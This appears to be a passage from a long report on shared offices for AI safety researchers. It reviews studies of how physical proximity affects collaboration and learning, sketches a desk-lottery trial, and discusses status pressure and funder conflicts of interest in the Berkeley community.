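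A host can also combine the rules by charging a fee and lowering it for some people. If the host in the example cuts the price for everyone until the 20 respected independent researchers can afford it, at least 120 people will want the 100 desks, and the host will again have to refuse someone. If only selected applicants get the discount, the host has to decide who deserves it. Lightcone later gave selective discounts at its conference campus, offering lower prices to projects it thought were good for the world and renting to a wide variety of others to cover its costs (Lightcone Infrastructure, *the lighthaven campus is open for bookings*).

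## How the distance between desks affects contact and collaboration

After choosing its users, a host has to decide where they sit. Much of the case for a shared office depends on the idea that people who sit near each other will meet, learn what the other knows, and start working together.

Two strangers have to go through several steps to collaborate. They have to meet, often by chance. Each then has to learn enough about the other's skills, interests and plans to see that a joint project could be worthwhile. Economists call the time and effort this takes a search cost. Most people also want to meet someone several times before they trust them with an unfinished idea. Finally, the two have to do the work, which is easier when they can talk in person. An office might help with only one of these steps. Researchers have measured contact, search and finished joint work in places that resemble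 a shared office, but they have mostly had to infer trust from how often people met.

### Selection and the effect of proximity

The best-known work on the subject is by Thomas Allen, a management researcher at MIT who studied engineers in research laboratories. *Managing the Flow of Technology* (1977) describes how steeply technical conversation fell with distance, mostly within the first few tens of metres. Some of those engineers presumably sat close together because they needed to talk, so distance may not explain all of the decline. People who work together tend to ask for desks near each other, and managers tend to seat teams together. Neighbours would therefore have more joint projects than other pairs of colleagues even if sitting close had no effect.

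A researcher can avoid this problem by studying people who became neighbours for reasons unrelated to their work. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, found such a case at Jussieu, a Paris university campus built with a lot of asbestos. The French government banned asbestos from public buildings after a 1996 report on its link to cancer. From 1997, a separate public body cleared the campus section by section, moving laboratories in five waves over 17 years. Labs often had to move at short notice, with little say in where they went.

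Before the moves, labs in the same building were 2.75 times more likely to collaborate than labs in different buildings. During the moves, when the asbestos work largely determined which labs were near each other, labs in the same building were only 14 per cent more likely to collaborate, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the original gap probably came from labs settling near the people they wanted to work with, although the new neighbours had also had less time to start collaborating.

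Forced moves are still weaker evidence than random assignment, because an influential lab might have lobbied for a particular spot. If labs had lobbied to be near their partners, collaboration should have started to rise before they moved together, but Catalini found no such rise.

### Fewer new contacts when MIT closed its campus

MIT stopped in-person research on 23 March 2020 because of the pandemic. *The Effect of Co-location on Human Communication Networks* (Carmody, Mazzarello and colleagues, 2022) used the closure to study how people make new contacts. The study analysed 18 months of email among 2,834 faculty members and postdoctoral researchers and looked for weak ties, meaning links between two people with no contact in common. News from another part of a university tends to travel through such links, since close colleagues mostly know the same things.

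The number of new weak ties formed each weekday immediately fell by 38.7 per cent. The total number of weak ties on a given day fell by only 6.2 per cent, and the number of links within and between research units barely changed. People mostly kept the contacts they had and made fewer new ones. By July 2021, the estimated loss had reached around 5,000 weak ties, or a little under two per person.

Carmody and colleagues found that during the pandemic, new weak ties fell and stayed low among people in different labs whose offices were within 150 metres of each other. They found no significant change among people whose offices were further apart, who would seldom have met by chance anyway. Illness, closed schools and cancelled travel would have affected both groups, so this difference is better evidence that proximity matters than an overall fall in new contacts would be.

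Within a single lab, the number of new weak ties rose, probably because people had to email what they would once have said across the room. Email is an imperfect measure of contact because people also use it instead of meeting.

In autumn 2021, many MIT labs brought researchers back for at most three days a week. Colleagues who worked near each other began to form new ties again, but the overall number of new ties was no higher than expected without the return.

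### A 90-minute meeting at Harvard

*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a single meeting could lead to a joint project. Harvard Medical School was offering up to $800,000 in grants for new uses of medical imaging, and each team needed at least one member who had attended an evening event. About 400 people came over three nights, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of four rooms. In each room, half the people stood beside posters of their ideas for 45 minutes while the others walked around, and then they swapped.

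Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the participants' posters and contact details. People in different rooms therefore had the same written information about each other as people in the same room, and missed only the conversation.

Among pairs who attended on the same night, 0.28 per cent of those in the same room applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16 per cent of those in different rooms, an increase of 75 per cent. This means 19 pairs from the same room applied together, when about 11 would have done so without the meeting. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few cases, and Boudreau and colleagues give a range of 4 to 112 per cent for the increase.

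The benefit went to people who already worked in the same clinical area, such as two neurologists. The approximate counts below are calculated from the paper's totals and percentages.

| Pairs who attended on the same night | Number of pairs | Pairs who applied together | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same clinical area, same room | 820 | 11 | 1.3% |
| Same clinical area, different rooms | 2,380 | 9 | 0.4% |
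| Different clinical areas, same room | 5,880 | 8 | 0.14% |
| Different clinical areas, different rooms | 17,590 | 24 | 0.14% |

Sharing a room made no visible difference for two people from different clinical areas. One conversation may be enough for people with a common background to form a plan, while others need more time to understand each other's work.

The researchers also placed the posters at random within each room, and people whose posters were side by side were no more likely to apply together. A few metres seem not to matter when everyone is walking round and talking.

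Existing relationships affected who applied together much more than meeting at the event did. Two people who had published together before were nearly 12 percentage points more likely to apply together, roughly a hundred times the effect of sharing a room at the event. Two thirds of the applications included only one person from the event, so most applicants had found their partners elsewhere.

### Years in the same building

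Neighbours can meet every day for years, which gives them more chances to build trust than one evening does. Catalini followed 383 pairs of labs that the Jussieu moves brought into the same building. In an average year, 0.4 per cent of all pairs of labs on the campus published together. For the new neighbours, the chance rose by about 1.5 percentage points, or about one more pair publishing together each year for every 68 pairs that became neighbours. This rise is the basis for his headline figure of 3.5 times. Where he knew which floor the labs were on, sharing a floor had about twice the effect of sharing a building.

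The increase began at least two years after a move. Some of the projects must have started earlier, because research takes time to do and publish.

The moves also separated 248 pairs of labs that had been neighbours, which let Catalini test whether proximity mainly helps people find each other or mainly makes joint work easier. If it mainly makes joint work easier, collaboration should fall once the labs are in different buildings. He found no clear fall and concluded that the difficulty of finding collaborators was the more important barrier. In his newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, Matt Clancy similarly concludes that being close matters for starting a working relationship and much less for continuing one.

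This conclusion is less certain than the finding that new neighbours collaborate more. The estimates for separated labs are noisy, and labs that worked on similar topics seem to have collaborated less after moving apart. Being able to meet easily may have made marginal projects worth doing for these labs.

At Jussieu, the gains from moving together came mainly from labs that worked on different topics, the opposite of the Harvard result. Catalini argues that labs with similar interests already read the same journals and meet at the same conferences, so a shared corridor adds little. However, his estimates for similar and dissimilar labs are so imprecise that the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

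New neighbours may also have replaced other partners. While labs were away from their original sites, the share of their on-campus co-authors who were neighbours rose by 1.6 percentage points, but the share from labs elsewhere on campus fell by 3.7 points. Catalini treats this comparison as descriptive because the moves changed much else about the labs' work. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to assume that every project between neighbours is an additional one.

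MIT also moved many of its researchers between buildings because of renovations and new construction. *Spatial proximity matters* (Salazar Miranda and Claudel, 2021) used these moves to study 961 researchers between 2005 and 2015. It compared pairs who came to share a building for the first time with pairs who never shared one. In the third year after a move, the new neighbours published 2.7 more joint papers a year for every hundred pairs, and by the fifth year the increase had settled at 1.85. These figures overstate the number of separate papers, because a paper by five of the researchers is counted ten times, once for each pair among them.

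The effect was larger in buildings that housed several departments from the same or related fields. This may help explain why the Harvard and Jussieu results conflict. People may gain most from neighbours whose work they can understand but whom they would not have met otherwise.

### Start-ups, kitchens and a Friday lunch

The closest match to a shared office for AI safety is a technology co-working hub in the United States. *Proximate (Co-)Working* (Roche, Oettl and Catalini, 2023) studied 251 start-ups that rented rooms there between August 2014 and January 2017. About 35 per cent of the companies left or closed each year, and the hub gave their rooms to start-ups from a waiting list. It favoured technology companies and local companies on that list, so the assignment was not fully random. An earlier version of the paper, *(Co-)Working in Close Proximity* (Roche, Oettl and Catalini, 2022),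 called it random, while the later version more accurately calls it exogenous, meaning that the companies did not choose their neighbours. The researchers also checked that companies close together were no more alike than other pairs.

The study tracked the software behind each company's website, such as tools for counting visitors or finding errors, because its researchers could not listen to conversations. If a start-up adopted a tool that another already used, they treated this as a sign that knowledge might have passed between the two. They compared 10,840 pairs of companies on the same floor, measuring the walking distance between their rooms.

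A start-up was 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt a tool from a company within 20 metres. Beyond 20 metres, companies on the same floor influenced each other no more than companies on different floors. The effect was stronger when a company had many similar products to choose from and absent when it had few, which fits the idea that people ask a neighbour for advice when a choice is hard.

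Common areas extended the distance over which proximity helped. *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the chance of adoption rose by 3 to 3.5 percentage points for companies within 20 metres of each other, whether or not they had a common area between them. For companies 21 to 30 metres apart, it rose by more than 4 points, but only if the route between their rooms passed through a shared space, such as a kitchen, the area by a lift or an open sitting room.

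A host could put the kitchen between two groups that have something to learn from each other. If each group has its own kitchen, its members have less reason to walk past the others. A less obvious drawback of adding floor space is that it puts more pairs of people too far apart to influence each other.

The hub held a lunch every Friday for about 250 people and recorded their order of arrival. Start-ups within 20 metres of each other went to more of the same lunches and were more likely to arrive within five places of each other in the queue. Similar companies also tended to go to the same lunches, but dissimilar companies that socialised learned the most from each other. Sitting close raised the chance of adoption by 3.7 percentage points for two companies in different markets, but only 1.4 points for two in the same market.

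If this holds for researchers, a host should be cautious about letting people choose their own desks, because they will tend to sit beside people like themselves but gain more from sitting beside someone different. A team studying how neural networks represent information might learn more from a policy researcher across the corridor than from another team with the same methods, whose members it would probably seek out anyway.

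The result may not apply directly to AI safety researchers. Start-ups in the same market may be competitors who keep secrets from each other, whereas researchers working on the same alignment problem usually want to compare notes. Adopting a neighbour's software also takes much less commitment than starting a project together, because it requires no shared funding, no agreement about credit and perhaps only one conversation. Roche and colleagues also left out the hub's ground floor, where individuals worked at open desks, so their evidence concerns companies with their own rooms. At the Lightcone Offices, the three resident organisations fit that description better than the independent researchers did.

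Removing office walls can reduce face-to-face conversation, even though it brings people closer together. For *The Impact of the 'Open' Workspace on Human Collaboration* (2018), Ethan Bernstein and Stephen Turban used wearable sensors to record how often employees at two large companies interacted face to face before and after moving to open-plan offices. After the moves, face-to-face interaction fell by about 70 per cent, and people sent each other more electronic messages. One plausible reason is that people avoid starting conversations that everyone nearby will overhear, or put on headphones to concentrate. These employees already had colleagues and shared tasks, so the result may not apply to strangers who are looking for someone to talk to.

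### Why strangers at the Lightcone Offices may have started so few projects

Pace had the impression that strangers at the Lightcone Offices started few projects together. This fits the Harvard experiment, where past co-authors were far more likely to apply together than people who had just met.

The 40 people who came to Lightcone's office in a typical week in the summer of 2022 formed 780 pairs. If a first meeting had the same effect on each pair as it did at Harvard, these meetings would have led to roughly one extra project in total. Lightcone's users could meet many times, which should raise the number. The number could also be lower, because the Harvard researchers had come to an event about a grant that required at least two people per application. Lightcone offered desks and meals but no comparable reward for finding a partner.

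The long-run estimate from MIT is more encouraging. At 1.85 papers for every hundred pairs, 780 pairs would produce about 14 more joint papers a year, though the number of distinct papers would be lower because of the way the researchers counted. But that estimate is for five years after a move, among academics who publish a great deal. The Lightcone Offices closed after nineteen months, and at Jussieu nothing had changed after that long. AI safety researchers often publish on web forums within weeks, so their joint work should have appeared sooner than a journal article would. Even so, nineteen months is a short time to meet someone, come to trust them and finish a project.

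Many pairs of users had much less time than that, since the MATS scholars left after a season. If each of the 140 or so people with access in the summer of 2022 had been equally likely to come in, any two would have been there in the same week only about one week in twelve. In practice, the regulars saw each other far more often, and the others hardly met.

The office may also have brought together people who would have met anyway, since many of them read the same forum, attended the same workshops and had worked for the same few organisations. If Catalini is right that proximity matters most where people would not otherwise meet, established Berkeley researchers had less to gain than newcomers. The MATS scholar who reported learning much faster in Berkeley was a newcomer.

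Judging by the evidence from the co-working hub, the extra floor was a poor place for a cohort of scholars to learn from the researchers on the other floor, unless the two groups met at meals. Lightcone may have had no room for the scholars on the original floor.

Neither Pace's own observations nor a careful count of joint projects by Lightcone could have shown whether the office was increasing collaboration, because it had only 40 regular users and there was no second office for comparison. If the Harvard rates applied to those users, there would have been about two joint projects with the meetings and one without them. Even after comparing more than 26,000 pairs, Boudreau and colleagues could not say whether the effect was as small as 4 per cent or as large as 112 per cent.

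Conversations are much more common than new projects, so a small office can learn more by counting conversations. Lightcone could have assigned some desks at random and asked users each month who they had eaten with, taken advice from and met for the first time. If people at nearby desks named each other no more often than people at distant desks, Lightcone would have known within a few months that seating made little difference.

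## Whether working in one place improves research

Supporters of shared offices usually claim that researchers who work in one place will talk to each other, learn faster, have better ideas and produce better results. A host could count conversations to check whether people at neighbouring desks talk, but that wouldn't show whether their research improves. The evidence that working in one place helps research comes mostly from companies and universities, and it is much stronger for beginners than for established researchers.

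### What software engineers learned from their teammates

*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) followed software engineers at a large American online retailer from 2019 to 2024. Before an engineer's code went live, colleagues had to review it and write comments, much as researchers comment on a draft. The retailer's headquarters had two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. Some teams sat in one building, while others were split between the two, often because there was no free desk near the team when a new recruit joined. When the offices closed in 2020, everyone worked from home, so any advantage of sitting together should have disappeared.

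While the offices were open, engineers whose whole team sat in one building received 23.9 per cent more comments on each piece of code than engineers whose teams were split between buildings. Most of this gap disappeared after the offices closed, when engineers on the one-building teams lost about 1.5 comments per piece of code relative to the others. The estimated effect of sitting together is therefore 18.3 per cent, based on 174,014 comments to 1,055 engineers. Feedback from people outside the team showed no such change, so the one-building teams were probably not just doing work that needed more review.

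Working a ten-minute walk apart reduced feedback as much as working in different states did. Teammates in the same building exchanged 14.5 per cent less feedback if even one member of their team was in another building, probably because the whole team then met by video.

The people with the most to learn lost the most feedback when the offices closed. Women whose teams had worked in one building lost 3.7 more comments per piece of code than women whose teams had been split between buildings. For men, the difference was 1.0. Women asked fewer people for feedback once they had to ask online.

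After the retailer told staff in 2023 to come in three days a week, some engineers wrote better code. Compared with engineers on scattered teams, those whose teammates were all based at headquarters became 2.2 percentage points less likely to add files that someone soon deleted, and 1.4 points less likely to introduce a serious bug. These differences are large, since only 15 per cent of all changes included such a file and 3.5 per cent caused such a bug. Newer and younger engineers gained roughly twice as much as the average.

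Engineers who had sat with their team before the pandemic also wrote better code while everyone was at home, which suggests they had learned something lasting. But Emanuel and colleagues had no data on code quality from before the offices closed, so the teams that sat together may have had better engineers from the start, even though the study compared engineers of similar age and experience.

This teaching took up experienced engineers' time. While the offices were open, senior engineers whose teams worked in one building wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month than those whose teams were split between buildings, a substantial loss given that the average engineer wrote about two. Most of the gap disappeared once the closure separated them from their colleagues. One senior engineer at the retailer called the results "a punch in the gut". She had felt more productive at home and had worried that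 this was because she was mentoring less.

In 2022 the retailer encouraged staff to come in two days a week, but they averaged 0.6 days, and code quality was similar whether or not an engineer's teammates were at headquarters. Under the stricter rule of 2023, attendance rose to 1.9 days, but an engineer on a headquarters team was still near only 27 per cent of teammates on a typical weekday, because people were often at home on different days. A host whose users come in part of the time could therefore gain a good deal by getting them to come in on the same days.

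Junior engineers can now ask an AI assistant many questions they would otherwise ask a colleague. The data on comments end in December 2020, before such assistants were in common use, so the effect of proximity on feedback may be smaller today. The gains in code quality date from 2023 and 2024, when engineers could already use AI assistants, which suggests that colleagues still helped. Assistants have improved a great deal since then, and may replace much of the routine feedback and save senior people's time. They are less likely to replace a colleague who hears about a plan over lunch and raises an objection without being asked.

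### Having ideas and carrying them out

In *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation* (2022), Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav studied how people come up with ideas, which happens earlier in a project than code review. According to Nature Asia, they recruited 1,490 people at a telecommunications infrastructure company's sites in five countries and paired them at random. Each pair met either in person or by video, thought of new product ideas and chose one to submit. Pairs who met in person had more ideas and more creative ones, but pairs on video were no worse at choosing among their ideas.

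Scientific American also reports that the ideas the pairs chose did not differ in quality. If the company had planned to develop only those ideas, it would have gained nothing from bringing people together. The extra ideas would be more useful to a research group that could return to them later.

Brucks and Levav also excluded some engineers in Poland, who met in a hotel conference room and often ignored the instructions, according to Medical Xpress (2022). Dropping a site after the experiment is never ideal, but the reason here is believable.

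Brucks thinks people are most creative when their attention can wander, and she recommends turning the camera off while thinking of ideas. If she is right, the problem is staring at a screen, and two researchers talking by phone might do as well as two in a room. *Virtual collaboration hinders idea generation* (Horvát and Uzzi, 2022) called Brucks's work a first step towards finding out which ways of communicating are best for creativity. Her work also concerned single meetings, while researchers in a shared office may talk for years.

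*The impact of teleworking on employee idea generation* proposes, by contrast, that remote workers have more ideas because they can control interruptions and concentrate on a hard problem. This is compatible with the experiment, which compared two kinds of meeting and did not test working alone. Researchers may need both conversation with colleagues and uninterrupted time alone, and an office with a busy kitchen and no quiet rooms would provide only the conversation.

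*Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) measured how far 20 million papers published since 1960 and 4 million patents filed since 1976 disrupted their fields. A paper scores high if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on, and low if they usually cite both. Scores run from −1 to 1, and the study counted anything above zero as disruptive. The 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, while a 2001 paper on the human genome scores slightly below zero.

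Lin and colleagues found that 28 per cent of papers were disruptive when all the authors were in one place, compared with 22 per cent when they were more than 600 kilometres apart. Most of this gap came from other differences between the teams. After they adjusted for factors including field, period, team size, experience and the individual authors, the figures were 20.4 and 19.5 per cent. For patents, the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 1.7. Papers by distant co-authors received more citations in their first five years.

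Lin and colleagues used statements of what each author contributed to 89,575 papers to compare what the same scientists did when working with people in the same city and with people elsewhere. The scientists helped conceive the research 63 per cent of the time with people in the same city and 51 per cent of the time with people elsewhere. They performed experiments about equally often in both cases, at 42 and 43 per cent.

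In remote teams, people were also less likely to plan research together when one was much more senior. Two authors with similar citation counts conceived the research together 33 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent when one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. Local teams showed no such fall, perhaps partly because many of their junior and senior pairs were students and their advisers. Scientists may also look for a distant partner only once they have a plan and need a particular skill, and in that case being in the same city would not have brought the partner in any earlier.

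Lin and colleagues counted a team as local if all its members were in the same city. Two alignment researchers who each worked from home in Berkeley would therefore count as local. This makes the results better evidence for moving to Berkeley than for renting an office there.

### Influence from other departments

Researchers cite many papers that never changed their work. For *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance* (2021), Duede, Teplitskiy and colleagues therefore asked researchers in 15 fields how much two randomly chosen references from one of their recent papers had influenced their research choices. The ratings ran from 1, if the paper would have been very similar without the reference, to 5, if the reference had motivated the entire project, and covered about 12,000 cited works.

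Researchers were influenced most by work from their own institution, but less so when it came from their own department. In the main statistical model, sharing an institution multiplied the odds of a higher influence rating by 8.6 when the two papers had no measured similarity in topic, and by 2.8 when they were on the same topic. Duede and colleagues conclude that seminars, committees and dining halls expose researchers to unfamiliar work they would not otherwise have found.

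The survey could cover only works that authors had cited, which may exaggerate the effect. A chemist routinely cites other chemists, but would cite a linguist from the same university only if the linguist's work had really mattered. Nearly all the cited linguists would then be influential, even if most chemists had never learned anything from a linguist.

### Researchers who lost their colleagues

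If good colleagues make researchers more productive, losing them should make researchers noticeably less productive. In 1933 and 1934 the Nazi government dismissed 13.6 per cent of the physicists at German universities, 13.1 per cent of the chemists and 18.3 per cent of the mathematicians because they were Jewish or it considered them politically unreliable. Albert Einstein and John von Neumann were among them. Some departments lost many people, while others lost none.

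*Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2008) compared the publications of the scientists who stayed, using records from all 33 universities and technical universities between 1925 and 1938. Scientists whose departments had lost people did no measurably worse than the rest, even when the lost colleagues had worked in the same speciality. Losing a co-author, however, reduced a scientist's output by 12.5 per cent in physics and 16.5 per cent in chemistry, if both people were of average quality. This effect was limited to recent co-authors. The later journal version, *Peer effects in science* (2011), reports that even outstanding scientists had no effect on the productivity of their local peers.

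*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) tracked 5,267 co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists in American medicine who had died suddenly while still active. The co-authors' output, weighted by how often the journals they published in are cited, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. The fall was largest for those who worked on the most similar topics, but no larger for those at the dead scientist's own institution than for those elsewhere.

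The estimate for local co-authors is imprecise. Their output could have been anywhere from about 4 per cent lower to 13 per cent higher than that of co-authors elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues point out that an institution may have made up for the loss, and that the survivors no longer had a powerful colleague to help them compete for laboratory space. The first effect could cancel out the loss of good conversation, and the second could add to it.

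### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears when beginners and experts are considered separately. According to a library catalogue's abstract of *Peer Effects in Science*, the quality of local faculty strongly affected doctoral students but not professors. The abstract attributes this to young researchers not yet having a professional network outside their university. In the American study, the co-authors were all faculty members, and the effect of a death on them shrank with age until it was undetectable 25 years into a career. At the retailer, sitting together made no detectable difference to the feedback received by engineers who were neither young nor new.

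This makes it easier to believe the MATS scholar who reported learning more than three times as fast in Berkeley, but it gives no reason to expect a similar gain for the scholar's mentor.

Working together also matters more than working near each other. When the German professors lost colleagues from their departments, only those who had recently written papers with those colleagues became less productive. The retailer's engineers shared projects, met every day and could not release code until someone had reviewed it. In a building shared by separate organisations, most people have no such reason to read their neighbours' work.

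Duede and colleagues, by contrast, found strong influence between people in different departments. But they asked whether a colleague's work had changed a paper, while Waldinger measured how much scientists published. A conversation in a dining hall could persuade a physicist to write a different and better paper without increasing the number of papers. That benefit would hardly show in Waldinger's data, and it may be the one an AI safety office should want most, since a new researcher can easily spend a year on a question that turns out not to matter.

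The effect also depends on the stage of the work. A project needs its main idea early, but carrying it out may take months or years. If meeting in person helps mostly with ideas, a distributed team might get much of the benefit from a week together at the start, though none of these studies tested that. Newcomers who need frequent correction would gain less from such a week.

Finally, researchers can now learn a lot about each other's work without meeting. Waldinger thought local colleagues probably mattered even less in 2008 than in the 1930s, because communication had become so cheap. Respondents to Duede's survey had found 64 per cent of the cited works through a database search, and only 10 per cent on a colleague's recommendation. Machine learning researchers usually put papers online before a journal or conference publishes them, and alignment researchers often post unfinished ideas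 on LessWrong and invite comments. A shared office therefore mainly helps researchers learn what others do not write down, such as failed experiments, doubts about a well-known result, or the real reason someone dropped a project. Staff at AI companies may know many such things, but often cannot share them with outsiders.

### What a building shared by separate organisations can expect

An organisation that moves its whole staff into a shared building could expect its junior members to get more feedback. It could get the same benefit from its own office, so this favours the shared building only if the organisation would otherwise have worked remotely. If some staff work in another building, even a short walk away, the organisation may lose much of the advantage.

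The evidence from the retailer cannot show whether sitting near people from other organisations helps. Feedback from outside an engineer's team did not change with the team's seating, but Emanuel and colleagues used this as a check on their method. One-building and divided teams had lost about the same amount of contact with outsiders, so comparing them could not measure the effect of being near outsiders.

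Independent researchers and MATS scholars had more to gain from Lightcone's office, because many had no team and the scholars saw little of their mentors. Someone at the next desk who pointed out a mistake the day it happened might have saved a scholar several days. Managers expected the retailer's engineers to review each other's work, and a host could arrange something similar by asking each user to comment on one draft a month.

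Mentoring would take up experienced people's time, which could be a large loss in a field that depends on a few of them. Engineers on the headquarters teams wrote 11.7 per cent fewer programs under the retailer's three-day rule, and the loss came from the experienced ones. Suppose a senior alignment researcher loses 12 per cent of their output to mentoring, and a month of their work is worth ten months of a newcomer's. Each month of mentoring then loses the equivalent of 1.2 months of a newcomer's work, and five newcomers would each have to become 24 per cent more productive to make up for it. They might manage this over time, because they keep what they learn after the mentoring stops.

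A charity has more reason than a company to accept that drawback. During the closure, competitors hired away 1.2 per cent of the engineers in the retailer's one-building teams each month, compared with 0.9 per cent of those in divided teams, and the retailer lost its investment in them. But a donor who wants more good AI safety research loses nothing when a scholar leaves the office for a job at another organisation doing useful work.

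### Drawing lots for desks

A host with more good applicants than desks could measure its office's effect by assigning desks by lottery. It would first decide who was qualified, then ask all of them to agree to the lottery and to later follow-up. No host of a shared research office appears to have done this. Most organisations would refuse to let chance decide which of their staff could come in, so a lottery would best suit independent researchers and newcomers, who are also the most likely to benefit from the office.

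The host should give people who lose the draw enough money for a desk in an ordinary co-working space. Otherwise the comparison would combine the value of good colleagues with the value of having a desk at all. The host should also hold separate draws for beginners and experienced researchers, and keep the losers from coming in regularly as guests.

After a year, each person would submit their best piece of work, and outside researchers would rate it without knowing who had won a desk. The host could borrow the question from Duede's survey and ask what had most influenced the work and where the author had come across that influence. The host should also record how much feedback people received on drafts and whether they were still in the field two years later. It would have to follow the senior researchers in the office too, to measure what they gave up as well as what the newcomers gained.

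The more researchers' output varies, the more people a trial needs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, each group needs about 15.7 × (s/d)² people, where d is the difference to detect and s is the standard deviation of output among individuals. In the study of star scientists, the comparison group's weighted output averaged 18.3 in one year, with a standard deviation of 27.9. If AI safety researchers vary as much, a trial would need these numbers of people in total. The last column assumes that the host adjusts for people's output before the draw, and that this output has a correlation of 0.7 with their output afterwards.

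| Difference in yearly output to detect | People needed | People needed after adjusting for earlier output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,300 | 3,700 |
| 20% | 1,800 | 930 |
| 30% | 810 | 410 |
| 50% | 290 | 150 |

A host with 100 desks and 200 qualified applicants could detect an effect on output only if it were at least about 60 per cent, or 43 per cent after the adjustment. Ratings of quality should work better, because a few very prolific people would not dominate them. The host could then detect a difference as small as 0.4 standard deviations, which would lift an average researcher to about the 65th percentile of those without a desk. If three raters spent two hours each on every submission and earned $100 an hour, the ratings would cost $120,000, about 9 per cent of what Lightcone's office cost in an ordinary year.

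Winners of the draw would also have to come in, and most people with access to Lightcone's office did not do so in a typical week. If only half of the winners used their desks and the others gained nothing, the average difference between the groups would halve, and the host would need four times as many people to detect it. The host could require everyone who enters the draw to promise to come in at least three days a week if they win.

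Even a well-run trial in one office would measure the effect of the particular people there. Repeating the lottery for places with new groups, or in several offices, would reduce this problem and also provide enough participants. If MATS had assigned places in a shared office by lottery among all 631 of its participants, it could have detected a difference in ratings as small as about 0.22 standard deviations, a little over half the smallest difference detectable with 200 people.

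## Effects on status and independent thinking

Researchers who see each other every day learn from each other, but they may also start to say what the people around them want to hear. The risk is greater in a small field, where someone in the same office may later review their grant applications or decide whether to hire them. By late 2022, Habryka thought that Berkeley's shared offices, including his own, had made this problem worse.

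### Habryka's account of Berkeley

In October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed, Habryka wrote a long list of worries about the alignment community, which he later published with the reasons for the closure. He thought "inner circle dynamics" had become much worse since Lightcone and Constellation opened and more money and status arrived. Although he was usually well informed, he worried that others would leave him out of some important event or group. Independent researchers waiting to hear about a grant probably felt this more than he did, since he ran one of the two offices.

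Habryka also wrote that many of the alignment researchers he had talked to found it hard to think clearly in that environment. Many told him they thought better after leaving Berkeley or distancing themselves somewhat socially from the core of the community. A lot of people he had considered promising a few years earlier, he wrote, now actively wanted to stay away.

When a reader of the closure announcement asked why leaving would help, Habryka mainly blamed a "strong, high-stakes but still quite ambiguous status-hierarchy" in the Bay Area. He felt he had to display "good judgement" and conform to a range of moral and intellectual positions to work there. He thought the pressure had grown since the fall of FTX, because money was scarcer and more projects were at risk.

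Alignment researchers often disagree about whose work is good, and they have no equivalent of a chess rating, which is based on game results. They may therefore judge each other by employer, confidence or whether someone's opinions sound sensible. A researcher in a shared office spends all day among people who may be forming such judgements, so even casual conversations can affect their status.

Pace remembered someone who had joined the office to work on a project and was looking for "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano". Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and had previously led a team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models. When Pace asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities they wanted to find, the person replied that they did not know much about him, but a colleague often used the phrase. Repeating a colleague's phrase without understanding it is harmless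 in small talk, but choosing research topics that way would do damage.

Habryka did not know whether evidence supported his own claim that people worked better elsewhere. People who move away also leave behind meetings, parties and requests for advice, which alone could help them get more done. Those who left and then struggled may have been less likely to tell him.

He also suspected that some of his unease was ordinary dislike of a social scene becoming more professional. He wrote that people who feel this way often invent elaborate reasons for preferring the old days. He felt slightly threatened by the growing expectation that alignment researchers should have advanced machine learning skills.

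These doubts weaken the claim about productivity more than the claim about status, since Habryka knew first-hand that he feared exclusion. How much the offices contributed to that fear is less clear. They opened just as funders were offering much more money, which would have given people more to lose even if everyone had worked from home. Some of the pressure also reached him online. Influential people privately asked him to delete LessWrong posts or warn their authors, but did not post comments disputing them. Some of these posts argued that OpenAI did not take alignment seriously.

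Habryka's account seems to conflict with that of the MATS scholar who learned more than three times as fast in Berkeley. Both could be right, because a newcomer mostly needs to learn what others already know, and an experienced researcher needs to notice where they are wrong. If so, a season in a shared office might suit many people better than several years, though nobody has tested this.

### Funders and grantees in one building

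At Constellation, grantmakers worked beside people who depended on their grants. Redwood Research, a non-profit that began technical alignment research in 2021, ran the office with money from Open Philanthropy, and many Open Philanthropy staff worked there. Open Philanthropy was Redwood's main donor and its paying tenant, and it also had to judge whether Redwood's research deserved more money.

A grantmaker who sees a team every week at a shared office may hear about a failed experiment months before it appears in a report, and can ask the colleague who doubted it from the start. But it is harder for grantmakers to refuse money to people they eat with, and applicants in other cities have to make their case in writing.

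Within about a week of the Lightcone Offices closing, an anonymous group called Omega published a critique of Redwood on the EA Forum. The group said its members included two technical AI safety researchers and that signing their names would have been professionally unwise. Readers therefore cannot check what the critique reports from private conversations.

Omega suspected that poorly controlled conflicts of interest had helped Redwood, a young organisation, win very large grants. It pointed to the seat that one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives held on Redwood's board, and to personal relationships between Redwood's leaders and Open Philanthropy's grantmakers. In a later comment, Omega estimated that Redwood could have produced at least as much research, of at least the same quality, for $4 million to $8 million over two years. By the group's count, Redwood had received about $14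 million for its own work.

Even if Omega was right about the grants, the building was at most one cause among several. The board seat and the personal relationships would have existed even if Open Philanthropy's staff had worked across town.

The building may have had more effect on what Redwood published. Omega argued that Redwood had little need to publish to impress its main funder, Open Philanthropy, which already knew Redwood's plans and current thinking. Writing papers also takes time away from research, which is an ordinary reason to publish less. Still, if people in a building tell each other their results and see less need to write them down, everyone outside learns less, and another funder would find it harder to judge the work independently.

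A grantmaker also gets less information from its advisers when they all have lunch together. Ten people in one office may all praise a proposal because they have all heard the same respected person praise it. If a grantmaker averages the estimates of n advisers, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the average is only as accurate as one from n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent advisers. Ten advisers are then only as accurate as about five independent ones if the correlation is 0.1, and fewer than two if it is 0.5.

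### Complaints about Constellation, and the replies

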